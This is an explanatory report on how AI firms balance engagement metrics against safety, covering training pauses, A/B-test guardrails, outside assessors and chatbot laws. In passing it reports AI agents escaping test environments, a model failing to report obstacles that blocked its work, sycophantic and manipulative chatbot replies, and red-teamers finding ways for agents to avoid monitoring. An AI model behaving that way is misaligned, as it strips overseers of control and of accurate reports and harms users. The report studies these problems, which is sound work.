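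The reliability of a safety case depends on the people who judge it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days after the company announced the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI says it can't yet make the safety argument as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, and calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". Nine weeks after publishing the paper, OpenAI named revenue as the main goal for its staff.

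OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public, and requires the model to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of the document, reports that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. A new central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

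The review before staff use is important because a model can do damage without reaching customers. Once employees use it for real work, it can access the internet, OpenAI's Slack messages and the company's source code. A review held only before public release would come too late for these risks.

OpenAI has released a model despite some bad test results. When it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it reported that the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI released it and added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions. The decision may have been reasonable, but a launch gate would have ruled out this kind of trade-off.

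### Anthropic and the other companies

Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI's August pause. It argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios reported that both companies were slowing some releases or giving models to selected partners first, but that neither was stopping.

Anthropic's models had also escaped from test environments. The company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three such incidents, all in tests run with outside partners whose networks were misconfigured. Afterward it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). This was a sacrifice, because those engineers would otherwise have been building things that customers pay for. In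 terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, Anthropic was moving effort to work that is harder to measure.

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think the precautions don't go far enough. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

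Mills's report is good evidence of disagreement inside the companies, but it can't show what share of employees hold this view or whether they are right. If the companies do keep these models from the public, concern about severe risks will have changed what they release more than any measure has so far. They may also hold a model back because they are short of computing power or want to use the model for their own research.

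Much less is known about how safety results affect releases at Google, Meta and xAI. Meta reviews each new version of its AI characters for safety, but its published results don't show whether the review ever changed a release. OpenAI's record may look worse than its competitors' partly because it has disclosed more.

### Severe risks and everyday harm

Concerns about hacking and escaped agents led OpenAI to stop training twice in three months. It is not publicly known to have held back a model for flattering users or encouraging emotional reliance. In that sense, its rules for catastrophic risks have influenced its decisions more than its measures of everyday harm have.

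One reason is that OpenAI defined in advance which capabilities would make a model Critical and what the company would then have to do. Nobody at a launch meeting in August 2026 had to argue from scratch that Astra's hacking ability was serious. OpenAI has published no similar threshold for emotional reliance, so staff worried about a poor score have to persuade their colleagues each time that it matters.

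The victims are also easier to identify than those of everyday harm. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, and government agencies could complain about what OpenAI's agents had done, but a person who has come to depend on a chatbot may be grateful for it. Laws have reinforced this difference. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework to show how its rules for the most serious risks fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. For everyday harm, much of the legal pressure has come from lawsuits after someone was hurt, including five wrongful death cases that OpenAI faced by November 2025.

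The two kinds of measures also affect the business differently. OpenAI's September pause delayed research, but people and businesses could still use ChatGPT and build on the company's models. A strict limit on emotional reliance might force OpenAI to withhold a model that people like, which would directly affect the number of daily users, a figure Turley wanted to increase.

The rules for severe risks have also had failures. At OpenAI, they led to a forceful response after a failure but didn't prevent it. The company's agents escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the August 7 announcement. Until then, its monitoring hadn't covered all training runs in which models could use tools. OpenAI says that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical, and that it is rewriting the document.

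Measures of everyday harm helped OpenAI change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and clinicians found the new answers clearly better. Unlike a pause in training, this kind of change can help people who are already talking to a chatbot.

### Has any company accepted lower usage for safety?

GPT-5 may be the closest OpenAI has come to accepting lower usage in exchange for a safer model. It validated people less, and some users disliked it enough that Turley treated their reaction as a business problem. But OpenAI has not published how much usage it lost, if any, or whether its tests had predicted a loss. It also restored GPT-4o within days of the complaints, which suggests it wasn't prepared to accept the full loss that might have followed.

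In September 2026, OpenAI stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 plan. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the company wanted to preserve computing capacity for existing subscribers. This halt in sales is easy to confuse with the voluntary safety pause that Altman was discussing with staff at about the same time.

Smaller companies provide clearer examples. Character.AI, a companion app popular with teenagers, announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Parents had already sued the company, so it also had a financial reason to act. Slingshot AI probably lost little by excluding a sycophantic prompt for Ash, but it had set the limit before it saw the result.

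Strong evidence that safety metrics affect releases would be an A/B test in which a safer model had lower retention and the company launched it anyway. Companies have little reason to publish such a test. Investors might see it as a weakness, and the public might ask why the company had been running the less safe version.

A company that gives up users for safety may lose them to a less careful competitor. OpenAI has made a similar argument about training. In a proposal summarized in ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage and asks AI developers to adopt common rules for when they must stop. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or what a company would have to do to pass it.

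## What can keep hard-to-measure goals from being neglected?

A company can protect a neglected goal by changing how it turns its metrics into a decision. The main choice is between a penalty and a limit. With a penalty, the company subtracts harm from growth at a fixed rate:

score = growth − penalty × harm

A company that sets a limit on harm picks the version with the most growth among those within the limit. The table compares three hypothetical versions of a chatbot. Each percentage point increase in harmful answers lowers a version's score by 3 points, and the limit is an increase of 0.5 percentage points.

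| Version | Gain in retention (points) | Rise in harmful answers (points) | Score with the penalty | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| C | 8 | 2 | 2.0 | No |

With the penalty, C scores highest because its growth outweighs its harm. A larger penalty would change that result, but a sufficiently popular version could still outweigh it. The limit excludes C however popular it is. But the limit favors B over A because harm below it isn't penalized, which gives teams a reason to let harm rise to the limit. A company can avoid this by using the limit to exclude C and then choosing A over B because A has the better penalized score.

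Engineers can also build a limit into training. Meta used fixed weights in its experiment with heart reactions. In Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, engineers instead train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the rule for training the chatbot, which in words is:

maximize average helpfulness − β × distance from the original model, provided that average harm ≤ τ

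Here τ is the cap, and β sets how strongly training discourages the chatbot from drifting away from the model it started as.

This method doesn't guarantee that the finished model will obey the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points this out and proposes a version with a statistical guarantee. The limit also applies only to the average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) acknowledges the same weakness in its own variant and argues that a limit on every answer would make training brittle. Suppose harm scores run from 0 to 1 and the cap is 0.05. A chatbot that gives the worst possible answers to 2% of users and harmless answers to everyone else passes with an average of 0.02. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which encouraged the harmful plans of a small group of gullible users, had roughly this pattern.

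A company can also override its own limit, as Meta did when it released V14 of its AI characters. That exception may have been sensible, but companies will be most tempted to make exceptions for versions that look popular.

### Guardrails in A/B tests

Experimenters call this kind of limit a guardrail. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), the textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, distinguishes organizational guardrails, which protect the business, from trust-related ones, which reveal that an experiment has gone wrong. One trust-related check compares the sizes of the groups. If a company assigns people evenly but ends up with 50,000 in one group and 48,000 in the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The new version may be crashing before the software can count some users, in which case the experiment's other results are unreliable.

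A guardrail can send a change to people for a decision instead of blocking it automatically. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* describes an Airbnb experiment that stopped showing the house rules at checkout. Bookings rose, but review ratings, one of the guardrails, fell. After a result like this at Airbnb, a group of people decides whether the test should continue.

Guardrails can also give false alarms. *A dirty dozen* describes a Microsoft test that opened links from the MSN home page in a new tab. The home page's average loading time rose by 8.32%, although the page itself was no slower. People no longer needed the back button, which had reloaded the page quickly, so those fast loads disappeared from the average. A chatbot's rate of harm per conversation could instead falsely suggest an improvement. If an update leads people to start many more short, harmless conversations,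 the rate falls even if just as many people are harmed.

The burden of proof strongly affects which changes a company lets through. In an ordinary test, the company blocks a change only if it finds good evidence of harm, so a test too small to detect harm lets the change through. A non-inferiority test requires good evidence that the change is not worse by more than a set margin, so a test that is too small usually blocks the change.

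Spotify uses both kinds of test, according to *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. It recommends releasing a change only if:

- at least one success metric has clearly improved
- every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test
- no metric has clearly got worse
- checks on the experiment itself find no problem.

For example, a team that wants people to play more music might have to show that podcast listening hasn't fallen by more than the margin.

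### Harm too rare for a small test

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose a new model raises this by a tenth, to 0.077%. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 84,000 more people. The number of users an A/B test needs to detect such a change is approximately:

users in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

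Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂.

| Change to detect | Starting rate | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention rises by a tenth | 40% | 2,400 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania double | 0.07% | 34,000 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania rise by a tenth | 0.07% | 2.35 million |
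| The same rise, if the detector misses 10% of cases and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users | 0.07% | 6.6 million |

A small A/B test can therefore measure retention well and still miss a serious harm. With 50,000 people in each group, the company would expect 35 people to show these signs with the old model and 38 or 39 with the new one. Chance alone typically changes that difference by eight or nine people. The test would detect the rise only about 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate.

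With a non-inferiority test of the same size and a margin of a tenth, the company would rarely approve the harmful model, but it would also block a model as safe as the current one about 89% of the time. To approve such a safe model 80% of the time, it would need about 1.8 million users in each group.

The largest companies have enough users for this, since a group of 2.35 million is only 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users. But a larger test also exposes more people to the new model. If that model is worse, about 165 more people in the group would show signs of psychosis or mania during the week.

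### Tests aimed at vulnerable users

A company needs far fewer people if it tests a group in which harm is likely. If 7% of users in the group show these signs, about 22,000 users in each half of the test would be enough to detect a rise of a tenth, from 7% to 7.7%. However, the company would have to identify those people from their conversations and then give some of them a model that it suspects is worse for people in crisis, which would be hard to defend.

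Engineers can avoid this problem by writing test conversations. If the old model responds badly in 8% of simulated crises and the new one in 16%, about 255 conversations per model are enough to detect the difference without putting users at risk. OpenAI published its first dedicated tests for users under 18 with an update in August 2026. It ran its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those.

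However, test conversations measure what a model writes, not what happens to the person who reads it. They also cover only dangers that someone has thought of.

### Holding some users back

A holdout group is a set of users who don't get a company's changes for months or years. Facebook keeps such a group to measure the combined effect of many changes, as Collis explains in slides about a nine-year advertising experiment. A chatbot company could use one to detect flattery that had built up over several updates.

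A short test usually predicts later usage correctly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed that an effect seldom changes direction over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

But the exceptions often involved the quality of content. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the formula's quality terms, including those that demoted clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison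 group's. A company that relied on a short test would have made the wrong choice in both cases.

Changes in the number of daily users also appear slowly. Experts at the workshop said that a ranking change on social media can take about a month to reach half its long-term effect. If it builds at a steadily slowing rate, a seven-day test captures only about 15% of the long-term effect.

Holdouts have drawbacks. Facebook learned about clickbait by leaving some people with a worse feed for two years. A chatbot company would have to keep an old model running, even if the new one were safer. *SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing changes in stages, warns that companies end most long-term holdouts without learning anything from them. It recommends starting one only with a clear question in mind.

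Most of the evidence comes from feeds, search engines and video services, although Sigerson and colleagues think chatbots may raise a similar problem. The long-term outcome measured is usually still a business metric. A holdout will therefore reveal harm to loyal users only if the company also measures how those users are doing.

### The case against more metrics

Every new metric gives a team something else to game and another reason to reject a good change. The second cost is easy to calculate. Suppose a harmless update has to pass ten independent guardrails and has an 80% chance of passing each. Its chance of passing all ten is:

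0.8¹⁰ = 0.107

If a harmless change had to pass ten independent guardrail tests, each with 80% power, the company would block it almost nine times out of ten. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* solves this by making each test more powerful. Each would need about 98% power for the whole decision to have 80%, which takes roughly 2.3 times as many users. A company with a limited number of users would have to run fewer experiments or wait longer for each result.

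Sigerson and colleagues give an example of gaming. A company might find that people who are active on day 7 of an experiment tend to be active on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise but will no longer predict activity on day 60. The experts at the workshop generally preferred simple measures to elaborate scores, partly because managers need to know why a number has changed.

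The objection is a good reason to keep guardrails few and reserve them for serious harms. It is a weaker reason to track only one number, since Choi and colleagues found that people were less likely to confuse a metric with the goal when their pay depended on several measures of that goal. A company can also keep some measures out of its targets and its training. For instance, clinicians could grade a chatbot on test conversations that the engineers who train it have never seen.

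### Giving people the power to object

An expert with a veto can block a launch over something that no metric covers. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had mostly used its evaluations of hallucination and deception to track progress, not to block launches. It promised a stricter rule at the time, but there is no public example of OpenAI using that rule to stop a model that had done well with users.

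Expert testers will sometimes be wrong. Suppose they object to 10 updates and are right about two. If they can cancel updates, the company loses eight good ones. If they can only delay an update for a week while someone investigates, the company loses much less and can still catch both bad ones.

A veto also does little if the person who holds it reports to someone with a growth target. Facebook's integrity staff needed approval from executives who were protecting engagement. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of its nonprofit foundation, which controls the business. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, all but two of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. Most of the people overseeing safety also have duties to investors, though the overlap doesn't prove that they put profit first.

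Companies can also weaken the incentive to pursue growth, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend when important work is hard to measure. A company could pay product staff a fixed salary, or judge them on a broad set of results over several years. The support for this approach is mostly theoretical. It may also reduce effort, since Locke and Latham's research suggests that people work harder toward specific, difficult goals.

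### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Employees may hesitate to challenge a launch that their colleagues want. Outsiders have less to lose, and OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside testers can confirm a company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company.

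| Organization | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | Analyzing models' internal workings to monitor and debug training |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

The terms of Transluce's assessment pilot leave OpenAI with considerable control. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

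There are also some protections. Transluce accepts no payment, will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the Safety and Security Committee an unedited version of its findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo has a team of six for four months. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

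Critics say this isn't what Altman promised, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Staff had used Slack to discuss GPT-4o's flattery before the model's release. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

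OpenAI also helped decide what outsiders should look for. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors in September, including time for companies to fix problems before publication. Allowing time to fix a security hole is reasonable. But the first assessments concentrate on how models behave during training and inside the company, and none of the four tasks covers how managers weigh retention against a poor safety result. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest to the everyday harms that product metrics can encourage.

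Outside assessors can find problems a company has missed. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models, though its own agents' escapes had also given it a strong reason to.

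### Laws against keeping people talking

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require companies to answer questions that they would not let an invited assessor ask. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots by sending orders to Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI. It asked, among other things, how the companies make money from user engagement and how they develop and approve characters. But the FTC used a power meant for general studies, not for enforcing a particular law. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that such studies often take years to produce a public report.

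State legislatures have moved faster. California and New York passed chatbot laws in 2025, and more states followed in 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The 2025 laws mainly require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to respond to suicidal users, though California also requires break reminders for minors. Washington and Oregon went further in 2026 by restricting techniques that prolong use.

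Washington State's original bill, *HB 2225*, would have required companies to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques" that create or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Its examples included prompting a user to return for emotional support and giving excessive praise. The later text, *ESHB 2225*, requires only "reasonable measures" against these techniques, which gives companies more room to argue that they did enough. But the law lets people sue, according to the law firm Hunton.

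Washington's restrictions on these techniques protect only minors, and the law excludes general virtual assistants. Adults who depend on a companion chatbot get a reminder every three hours that it isn't human, but the law doesn't protect them from flattery or appeals to come back.

Oregon's law applies when a company has reason to believe that a user is a minor. If a minor wants to end a conversation, the chatbot can't respond with a message that "simulates emotional distress," according to Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm. This ban should cover some of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues studied, such as a companion pleading that it exists only for the user. It probably doesn't cover "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which involves no distress but kept people talking longer than any other reply in their experiment.
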